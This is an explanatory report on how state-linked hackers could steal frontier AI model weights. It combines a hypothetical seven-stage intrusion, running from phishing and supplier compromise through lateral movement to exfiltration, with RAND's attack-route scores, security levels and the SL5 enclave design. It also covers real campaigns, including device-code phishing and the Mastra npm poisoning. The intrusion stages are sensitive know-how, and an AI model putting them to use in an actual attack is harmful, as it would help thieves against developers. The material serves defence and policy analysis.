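# Theft of frontier model weights by state-linked hackers: the stages from phishing to exfiltration

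## What would be stolen, who would steal it, and in what stages

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that a long and costly training run adjusts until the model performs well. Systems such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude consist mainly of these numbers. The companies keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, where the company can refuse a request, look for misuse or close an account. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without these controls.

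The concern is greatest with frontier models, the most capable of their time, and with hackers who work for governments. RAND (2024), a US research institute, focused on protecting weights because they are the product of nearly everything a developer pays for: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

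### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning data

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Hardware fails routinely in clusters of thousands of chips, so a training job saves a checkpoint at intervals and restarts from the latest one after a crash. A developer holds many checkpoints of the same model, some from partway through training and others from later rounds of adjustment. Most are kept in large storage systems close to the training chips. More copies exist wherever the model runs, because servers must load all the weights into their chips' memory before they can answer a request. RAND counts five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

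A checkpoint's size is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. At one byte each, a precision that developers often choose to run models more cheaply, it takes up one terabyte. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger because it also holds the working numbers of the training method. Adam, a common method, keeps two of these for every parameter, often at four bytes each, which adds eight terabytes in this example. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need these extra numbers.

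RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so the two-terabyte checkpoint is a worked example and does not describe any particular company's model.

Few people need to read the weights directly. Researchers can test a model, and customers can query it, through an interface that doesn't expose them, and RAND points out that most uses work this way. Programs do need direct access, because training jobs write checkpoints, evaluation jobs load them, and servers load them each time they start. The accounts that run these programs can read the whole file at any hour, which makes them more useful to an intruder than most employees' logins. A small number of engineers who maintain storage and servers usually have similar access. If the developer rents its computing, the cloud company's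 staff can also get physically close to the machines.

Fine-tuning data shapes a model after its main training. It includes worked examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks with a way to check the result. It is far smaller than a checkpoint. A million text examples of 10,000 characters each take up about ten gigabytes, 1/200 the size of the two-terabyte model.

Fine-tuning data also passes through more hands. Researchers constantly read and edit it, and outside firms produce much of it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published by The Next Web, described how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. They took no weights, but the episode suggests how close such vendors are to a developer's systems. RAND left training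 data out of its study, partly because much of it comes from public sources or commercial sellers and is hard for a developer to control. That reasoning applies better to the huge text collections used in the main training run than to fine-tuning data, much of which a developer commissions and nobody else has.

### What a thief gains, and what is still missing

A thief who stole a closed model's weights would need little else to run it, just as with an open model. Developers of open models publish the weights, and anyone can then download them and run the model on their own machines, as the think tank ORF Middle East explains.

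*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, considers several possible motives. A thief could train the safeguards out of the model and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Stealing a model before its release could be even more valuable if the model speeds up AI research, because a country that lags behind could use it to develop its own systems. Banerjee finds the commercial motives less convincing. A state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI with a public service. Another government might pay for a copy, though not necessarily much if open models are only a few months behind. He also expects the weights to reveal the model's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections) but little about how the developer trained it.

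To run the stolen model, the thief first needs chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights fill 25 of them, and running the model takes additional memory. A government can get that many chips, but serving millions of users or running large teams of AI agents around the clock takes vastly more. A chip shortage therefore limits how widely a state can use a stolen model but hardly prevents it from using one.

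The thief also needs serving software, the programs that spread a model across many chips and feed it requests. Free versions exist, but someone has to adapt them to an unfamiliar model. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Doing that and retraining the model afterwards both take skilled engineers. A state with an AI industry has such people, but a criminal gang probably has to hire them or sell the stolen weights.

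Fine-tuning data supplies some of what the weights lack. It records what the developer wanted the model to do and how the developer taught it, and a rival can use it to train an entirely different model. A joint advisory published in September 2026 by three US agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI, offers indirect evidence of how valuable such data is. It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies say the companies sought reasoning steps and fine-tuning material, among other things. Companies that put this much effort into approximating a developer's data would presumably also want the data itself.

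### State-linked groups, criminals and insiders

A state-linked group, also called an advanced persistent threat (APT), is a team of hackers who work for or with a government and pursue a chosen target over months or years. A current example is Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic matched to this group. The campaign targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The hackers broke into companies that provide hotel Wi-Fi, a service their targets used, and redirected travellers' connections to machines the hackers controlled.

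A criminal gang wants money and will often pass over a well-defended company for an easier target. An insider, such as a disgruntled engineer, starts with a valid login and knows where things are. RAND's scales rank both one step below the leading state groups. In practice the categories overlap, because a government can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

Skill used to be the obvious difference between states and other hackers. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that AI has removed that advantage. His examples include a workshop for attack tools run by Chinese undergraduates. His claim is based on cases that one company caught and chose to publish, and Martin notes that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Even if Otto is right, a state can still wait, doesn't need the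 theft to turn a profit, and can reuse tools and access from earlier operations. RAND observes that, because of this reuse, one more attack costs a state much less than it would cost a newcomer.

### One intrusion in seven stages

The following intrusion is hypothetical. It combines methods that hackers have used separately against other victims, and it describes no known attack on an AI developer. The target is a company that keeps a two-terabyte checkpoint in encrypted storage and gets part of its fine-tuning data from a labelling firm.

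1. Research on staff. The group wants to know who deals with the training cluster, which suppliers the company uses and what software it runs. Conference talks, job advertisements and professional profiles answer much of this. Because the reading happens elsewhere, the company's own systems record almost nothing. An employee may report an odd approach from a recruiter, or somebody may spot a newly registered web address that resembles the company's. The group now needs a login.

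2. Phishing. A manager who handles outside contracts gets a message that appears to come from a supplier and signs in on a false page. Her account opens mail and shared documents but nothing on the cluster. From her mail the group learns which firm labels the data and how the deliveries arrive. It leaves behind the message itself, a login from an unfamiliar device and possibly a manager who has second thoughts an hour later. What the group lacks is a route into the research network, which her account cannot open.

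3. A compromised supplier. The labelling firm has weaker security than its customer. The group breaks in and takes over the account that the firm uses to deliver data. Some of the fine-tuning data is already within reach at this point, since the firm made it. Most of the traces are in the firm's logs, which the AI company cannot read. On its own side the company sees a familiar account, perhaps active at strange hours or connecting to machines it has never used before. The group next needs a machine inside the network that will run its programs.

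4. An unpatched control panel. From the area where deliveries arrive, the group can reach a web page on which engineers start and stop training jobs. The maker of this control panel published a fix for a serious flaw some weeks ago, and nobody has installed it. (With a zero-day there would be no fix to install.) Through the flaw the group runs its own programs on the panel's server. The web log shows unusual requests, and the server may show a new administrator account or a program that has no business there. The group still cannot read the checkpoints, for which it needs other credentials and a way past the encryption.

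5. Lateral movement to credentials and keys. The panel's server stores credentials for the jobs it launches. With these the group moves from machine to machine until it controls an account that can read the checkpoint storage and obtain decryption keys. Each move involves a login somewhere, so this stage can leave more records than all the earlier ones together: an account active on a machine where it has never appeared, traffic between machines that normally exchange none, a key request from an unfamiliar source. After this, the group has to find the right files.

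6. Collection. The group picks the newest finished checkpoint and the data sets that shaped it, and gathers copies on one machine. Reading two terabytes is less conspicuous than it sounds, because servers read the same files whenever they start. What looks wrong is the account that does the reading, or a disk that suddenly fills up on a machine with no model to run. The group needs a path to the outside and enough time to use it.

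7. Exfiltration. The copies leave for a computer that the group controls. The volume, the destination and the duration of the transfer can all give it away. Two terabytes may take anything from minutes to months, depending on the speed available, whereas ten gigabytes of fine-tuning data could pass for ordinary traffic. After that the group needs only the chips, software and staff to run the model, and the company has no means of getting the copy back.

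Intruders do not have to follow this order. A group with a good zero-day might skip the manager and the supplier, and an insider might begin at stage five or six. The traces help only if the company records them and someone checks them in time. An alarm at stage two may deprive the group of one password, but one at stage seven can still help, because a model uses all its layers to produce each answer and a checkpoint with some of them missing is far less useful than a complete one.

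### Whether a state has done it

No government or developer had publicly confirmed by 5 December 2026 that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The nearest official finding is the September advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI. It says the distillation probably went on with the Chinese government's knowledge, but distillation collects a model's answers through accounts and does not copy its weights. AESOP Academy (2026), an obscure website, wrote in April that US officials had spoken of weights copied to private Chinese hosts after brief public exposure, but it said the officials had not named the laboratories. A second-hand allegation with no named victim is a reason to keep looking, but it does not confirm a theft.

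Smaller losses are on record. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, referring to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's designs from an online forum where its staff discussed their work. ITPro, in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), reported that the hacker was not thought to have reached training data or algorithms.

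The Financial Times report of December 2026 on OpenAI and Anthropic is about their defences and does not allege any theft. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says security assessments found that both companies could fall short against skilled state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic objected that the assessors had no access to its internal systems.

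The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. The law may not require disclosure either. LawAI, a legal research institute, examined one AI incident and found it unclear whether existing state laws covered it. A government that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it quietly. Banerjee points out that if a thief offered the model to the public, the developer could identify it by using a secret phrase, planted beforehand, that triggers a recognisable response.

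No theft of frontier model weights has been confirmed, so the evidence comes from other sources. Specialists in state hacking have judged which routes are feasible and for which attackers. Case records show how state-linked groups moved through other organisations, and how intruders got into AI companies and their suppliers to take less valuable material. Field measurements and trials cover the early stages, including phishing and how long known flaws stay unpatched. Authorised attack exercises, in which a hired or government team tries to move through a real network, mostly cover the middle stages. Engineering analysis examines what encryption still protects once a model is running, while calculations and laboratory experiments examine how fast terabytes can be moved out of a building. The public knows about AI developers' actual defences only through what the companies disclose and what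 outside reviewers can check.

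## Expert threat analyses: attack routes and security levels

Most of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024). The study sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each one. It derives five levels of protection from these estimates. The estimates are specialists' judgments, checked against known attacks where possible.

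### How RAND arrived at its numbers

RAND interviewed 32 people, according to its methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists. The researchers also read academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press accounts.

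The researchers normally listed an attack if it had worked against a real computer system, though not necessarily an AI company's. They also included some new attacks that most of the experts who commented considered likely, and a few that several experts said states had used but for which there is no public evidence. Without this last group, the list would miss some of the most advanced state methods, but outsiders cannot check these entries.

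The experts first estimated how feasible each attack was. They then reviewed the provisional scores, objected where they disagreed, and discussed their disagreements in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each final score roughly reflects the middle of the experts' opinions and is not a calculated average. The researchers discarded any opinion that the historical record contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not carry out an attack they had already carried out several times.

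### Five classes of attacker

RAND's operational capacity (OC) classes run from OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources available to a single operation, so the same government can fall into different classes depending on how badly it wants the target.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
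| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A top state's few highest priorities |

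RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside syndicates, even though they lack a syndicate's ten people and million-dollar budget, because a company has to spend about as much to defend against an insider as against a syndicate.

A state-linked group on an ordinary assignment belongs to OC4. The study estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. An OC5 operation has a budget a hundred times larger, and its hackers can use access that the state has built up over decades. A developer's risk therefore depends heavily on whether a foreign government treats its model as a routine target or a top priority.

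### Phishing, suppliers and unpatched software

The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing real credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software. The other four cover attacks through suppliers, the use of human agents, physical entry, and access to hard-to-reach data or networks, including by wiretap. The routes range from a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a device to a military takeover.

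Each route has a score from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. These are RAND's scores for the routes closest to the hypothetical intrusion, with a few others for comparison:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, including phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
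| Unpatched software for which a fix exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| An individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment from suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside firms that hold sensitive information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expanding access after entry | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure extra copies of data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
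| Digital access to a disconnected network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Even an amateur has a 40 to 60% chance of succeeding through either phishing or unpatched software, and a lone professional has a 60 to 80% chance. The unpatched control panel is an example of the second route. Another, given by RAND, is the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

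The classes of attacker differ more clearly in their chances of succeeding through a supplier. An amateur has at most a 20% chance of exploiting a service or piece of equipment that the target uses, a syndicate 60 to 80%, and a state-linked group more than 80%. The labelling firm in the hypothetical intrusion fits this row insofar as its account leads into the developer's network. It also fits the row for outside firms that hold sensitive information, where a state-linked group's chance is only 40 to 60%. That figure may be lower because an attack counts as a success only if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, and few vendors hold anything that would help. If so, the row is a poor guide to the chance of stealing fine-tuning data, which the labelling firm has on its own machines.

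The scores are for an average technology company with only basic security. A frontier developer should have better security, so attacks on it should be less likely to succeed. But where an attack consists of beating a particular defence, RAND told its experts to assume that the defence was in place, so the last row of the table applies to a network with no outside connection.

Multiplying the scores for individual steps does not give a reliable probability that a whole intrusion will succeed. For an intrusion that needs a successful phish, a compromised supplier service and an unpatched panel, treating the steps as independent would give a lone professional a probability between 7% (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6) and 26% (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8), and a state-linked group at least 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The steps are not independent, because the same team takes them all. Each score also already includes the attacker's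 ability to do whatever has to come first, so multiplying counts some obstacles twice. In addition, a group that fails on one route can take another or try again. If five amateurs each had an independent 50% chance of phishing somebody at the company, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 97%.

The estimates are more useful for comparing attackers and finding gaps. A company that has dealt only with criminals has had little reason to guard against a planted job candidate, an armed break-in, or a side-channel attack, which reads secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. All three routes score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and score higher for states. RAND's text gives the number of such routes as eight, but its table contains nine.

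RAND found that expert opinions varied little on ordinary computer intrusion but a great deal on suppliers, human agents and physical entry. The experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. The scores for phishing and unpatched software are therefore more reliable than those for suppliers, and all scores are least reliable in the two right-hand columns, which matter most for theft by states.

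The percentages are expert estimates. Nobody counted how often states had tried to phish AI developers or how often they had failed, and the table doesn't show how many attempts to expect in a year. RAND thinks its figures may be too low, since experts cannot score methods they have never heard of and most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone finds them. The figures may also be too high, because people who investigate break-ins see the attacks that worked, and a failed one may leave nothing to investigate.

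The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked several with an asterisk, including those for social engineering and distillation, because it expected these attacks to change quickly. The study gave a state-linked group only a 20 to 40% chance of succeeding at distillation. That looks low after three US agencies alleged large-scale distillation in September 2026, although collecting a model's answers is not the same as reproducing the model.

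### Security levels SL1 to SL5

Each security level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND first assigned each measure to the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on the attack it counters. For example, supplier services first score above 1 at OC2, so reviews of suppliers' security appear at SL2. The experts then adjusted the lists. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also does everything that SL1 to SL3 require.

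SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible settings. It includes multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), access logs, fairly regular software updates and basic staff training. These measures can stop amateurs but few more capable attackers.

A company at SL2 applies good security practice everywhere. It keeps weights on servers rather than laptops, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated key management system, and tracks every copy of the weights on its network. Sensitive actions require a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is signing in. The company also installs updates frequently and has outsiders test its defences. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

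SL3 reduces the number of people and programs with access to the weights. Authorised staff use a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and strict access controls can require approval from more than one person. Automated monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, and decoy systems lure intruders into revealing themselves. Suppliers must be as secure as the company itself, and RAND includes air-conditioning suppliers in this requirement. At this level, an intruder must defeat two independent layers of security.

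From SL4 on, the company no longer relies on software at critical points. It isolates the storage that holds the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it even from the machine's administrators. The security team looks for zero-days itself, and other departments cannot overrule it. The company has four independent layers of security. It also vets its investors, presumably because attacks that exploit leverage over an organisation score 1 for every attacker class below OC4.

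SL5 moves the weights to a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Software and hardware come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source, the number of independent layers rises to eight, and security takes priority over keeping the system running. Nobody may plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the first four levels, where it says systems "can likely thwart" their attackers. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community.

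In the hypothetical intrusion, the cheapest measures apply first. Frequent updates, which SL2 requires, would probably have closed the flaw in the control panel. A hardware security key would have made the manager's stolen password much less useful, but only if the company required one for ordinary email, and RAND's list includes it only for sensitive interactions. A state-linked group could still use a zero-day, so the higher levels are based on the assumption that someone will get in, and they focus on protecting the weights.

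The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3 and disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it reduced the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which contributed most to security, so a company that can implement only half of a level's measures gets little guidance on which to choose. The experts overwhelmingly supported the recommendations for well-built basic security infrastructure and for confidential computing, although confidential computing was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

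### The SL5 Standard and its weight enclave

In March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out in more detail what a developer would have to build to reach the top level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first draft, version 0.1, therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its 43 controls are additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

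The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can link several sites, but only through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which contain the machines that train, run or adjust the protected models. Every program in an enclave must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in the outer zone, in confined environments away from the weights.

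An enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave it, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The AI chips must keep the weights hidden from their host computers, encrypt what they send to one another and run only signed code. The building follows US intelligence standards for secure facilities, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks and interlocking double doors. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

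Suppliers deliver data to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens the data for hidden attacks, and people review at least a sample of whatever it flags. In the hypothetical intrusion, the labelling firm's account would give the group access only to this area, and not to any control panel. The group would still have the fine-tuning data it had copied at the labelling firm.

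The design depends on several assumptions, most of which Thiergart and colleagues state openly:

- The developer is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The outer network has no publicly accessible parts at all.
- The protected model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Otherwise the limit on outgoing data would not protect it, and the developer would need other controls.
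- Chips with the required features arrive in time. Commercial chips fell short when the draft appeared, and manufacturers have to build such features in years ahead.
- A private company can vet its staff well enough to find a foreign agent. The draft calls private vetting inherently limited and leaves open whether government has to help.
- Encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state. If they cannot, it may be impossible to train one model across several locations.

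The draft does not yet specify how low the limit on outgoing data should be. It also lets the company's own security chief certify the building, and lists whether such a certificate means much as an open question. The necessary chips were still missing, so nobody could yet test a finished enclave by attacking it. The case for the enclave rests on engineering arguments and the experience of the people who helped write the draft.

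### Ideas are harder to lock up than weights

The techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies RAND's method to them and lists 44 attack routes in the same nine categories. Six are new, including former employees, people who coax information out of staff in conversation, and people who read a researcher's screen over their shoulder. The paper also defines five insight security levels, one for each of the five classes of attacker, which build on the corresponding levels for weights.

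The study drew on 20 experts, fewer than the earlier study did. They rated each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score partly reflects how many experts agreed. The experts considered human intelligence (spies, informants and loose talk) the most serious threat.

Weights can stay on guarded servers because they are one large file that few people need to read. An insight, by contrast, may exist at once in code, on a slide and in the memories of a dozen researchers. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that its central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent that kind of leak, so the remaining defence is to divide the knowledge among staff and let few people have all of it. This becomes oppressive at the highest security level,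 where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

Neither study covers fine-tuning data. Both exclude raw datasets, although the second covers methods of selecting and cleaning data. Yet a thief can copy fine-tuning data as a file, like the weights, and it is nearly as hard to keep in one place as an insight.

### Whether a determined state can be stopped

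Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority (OC5) operation. Their disagreement is easier to follow with a specific claim in mind, for example, that an OC5 operation would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to get the weights within two years.

Sceptics argue that a model in use is harder to secure than a backup in a vault. It runs on thousands of chips that break down and need replacing, engineers keep sending it new code, and its output leaves the building all day. The company has to keep all of these paths open, and an attacker with a thousand people and several years needs to corrupt only one. Disconnecting the network may not stop such an attacker either. RAND's experts gave an OC5 operation a 60 to 80% chance of gaining digital access to a disconnected network and a 40 to 60% chance of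 defeating physical hardware security. US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

There is also the practical objection that companies will not do what SL5 demands. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers had reached somewhere between SL2 and SL3. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* put even a reduced version of SL5 at least several years away and warned that this kind of security would slow research a lot. Even the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who rejects fatalism in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that companies' plans will not stop sophisticated states. He also rules out security clearances for everyone involved because so many essential staff are not US citizens. A company that adopts only the convenient half of the list might get little of the protection despite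 bearing most of the cost.

Those who think the weights can be protected reply that getting terabytes out of a network is harder than getting into it. The 60 to 80% figure is the chance of gaining useful access to a disconnected network, since RAND counts any real progress towards the weights as a success. Sabotaging Iran's centrifuges took a small program sent into the network, whereas a thief of weights has to get an enormous file out. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows the transfer even if nobody has noticed the intruder. To get around the limit, the thief has to tamper with guarded equipment or carry storage devices out of a guarded building, which is riskier than hacking from abroad and harder to repeat after a failure. The defence also only needs to hold for a while, because a model that takes two years to copy out will probably be well behind the newest ones by then.

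This reply is persuasive for a model that never leaves an enclave, but the sceptics currently have the stronger argument about a popular chatbot, because it has to run on machines connected to the internet. RAND exempts production use from full isolation and says that serving customers at SL5 needs further research, and the SL5 Standard excludes public services from its network.

Even inside an enclave, strictly limiting outgoing data creates a new weakness. Large transfers between sites have to go on encrypted disks, so a few employees may sometimes handle a complete copy of the weights. A state would then try to recruit one of those employees and obtain the key, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that a private company can vet people well enough to prevent this.

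## Case records of state-linked campaigns

State-linked groups have used every method in the hypothetical intrusion, though rarely all of them against one victim and hardly ever against an AI developer. The evidence comes from security companies that watched the attackers, government agencies that investigated afterwards, and firms whose staff or products were targeted. Their reports are firmer evidence than RAND's scores because they describe real events, but most of the victims are ministries, manufacturers and think tanks.

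### Phishing AI staff and policy experts

In May 2024 someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed a few OpenAI employees asking for help with error messages. The attachment would have displayed a list of errors while installing malware that let the sender run programs, take screenshots and copy files. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender was a suspected China-based group known for pursuing political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI's security systems stopped the messages before they reached any work inbox. But the group had also emailed employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not cover, and OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source.

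Proofpoint's *Security Brief* evidently covers the same campaign, since the attachment has the same name. Proofpoint, an email security company, counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The malware, SugarGh0st, was a modified version of an old tool common among Chinese-speaking hackers, and Proofpoint did not consider it sophisticated. Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. This attempt on a frontier developer took few resources and was stopped by the first defence it met, so it is poor evidence of what a well-funded team could do.

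Hackers were more patient in later campaigns. In July 2026, a China-linked group that Proofpoint calls TA419 began emailing AI experts while posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a foreign policy expert. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes invitations to join a fake advisory committee or contribute to a fictitious Senate report. The first messages were harmless, so mail filters had little to detect. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake OneDrive login page. The hackers also posed as an Anthropic employee, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

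Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reports that TA419 wrote to fewer than ten people. The recipients worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy, so the hackers were probably after policy information. A stolen mailbox could still help with a later attack on a developer, because an email from an acquaintance's account is more convincing than one from a stranger. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) says Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

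Another China-aligned group, UTA0388, had used the same slow approach in mid-2025. It posed as researchers from invented institutions and held long conversations before sending malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*.

The Russian operators whom Anthropic matched to Midnight Blizzard got much further. They relied mainly on device code phishing, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Device codes let people sign in on equipment without a proper keyboard, such as a television. The user types a short code on the genuine login page, and the television gains access. In the attack, the victim types a code that the hackers requested, which signs in the hackers' machine. Because the login page is real, even a hardware security key may not help. Switching off device code sign-in for everyone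 who doesn't need it is safer. The group used its email platform to take mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also registered its own devices with its victims to keep its access.

### How one poisoned update reaches many companies

The best-known supplier attack is also Russian. The US government later attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps administrators manage networks. They altered Orion on the machines that assembled it, so SolarWinds signed the altered version and shipped it as an ordinary update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it from March 2020 onwards. The hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Nobody raised the alarm until that December, when the security firm FireEye traced a break-in on its own network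 to the update.

Hackers can now reach many companies without touching a vendor's build machines. Programmers assemble software from free packages that they download from public registries, and each package can pull in others. Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, distributes its packages through npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language. Microsoft (2026) reconstructed how hackers poisoned Mastra in June 2026:

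1. They took over the npm account of a maintainer who could publish packages across the whole project.
2. On 16 June they published a harmless copy of a popular date-handling package under a similar name.
3. At 01:01 UTC on 17 June they released a second version of the copy, this time with a hidden program.
4. From 01:20 they published new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages. In the main package, the only change was an added instruction to fetch the copy, in its newest compatible version.
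5. Any computer that then installed or updated an affected package also fetched the copy, and npm ran the hidden program during installation. The developer did not have to use Mastra for this to happen.

The fourth step took 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*.

Microsoft attributes the Mastra npm supply chain attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly targets the financial sector. The malware looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, copied browsing history and listed the software on each machine. On some machines the hackers then took direct control and installed more backdoors. They appear to have wanted money, but the same access would also be useful for stealing model weights. Developers routinely install Mastra on machines that hold cloud credentials and keys to AI services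 and that can access build systems, according to Vega's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

The project's control over who could publish failed. Vega describes the hijacked account as a stale one whose access nobody had revoked, while Microsoft says only that it belonged to a listed maintainer. Checking the publishing pattern did reveal the attack. Earlier versions had come from the project's automated pipeline, but somebody had uploaded the new one by hand from an account with an anonymous email address, and the public source code showed no matching change. Microsoft's monitoring recorded the first poisoned Mastra package eight minutes after publication, but it may not have recognised the package as malicious then, and build systems install updates at all hours without human approval.

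Pinned versions would have protected many users. A project that pins its software lists the exact version of every package it uses, including those that other packages pull in, and installs nothing newer until somebody changes the list. Mastra 1.13.0 was clean, so a project pinned to it would have kept installing clean code. Pinning fails if somebody updates the list while a malicious version is available. It also blocks security fixes, so a company that pins everything has to track fixes itself or it will end up with more outdated software, like the control panel in stage four. Microsoft also recommends stopping packages from running programs during installation, which would have kept the Mastra program from running.

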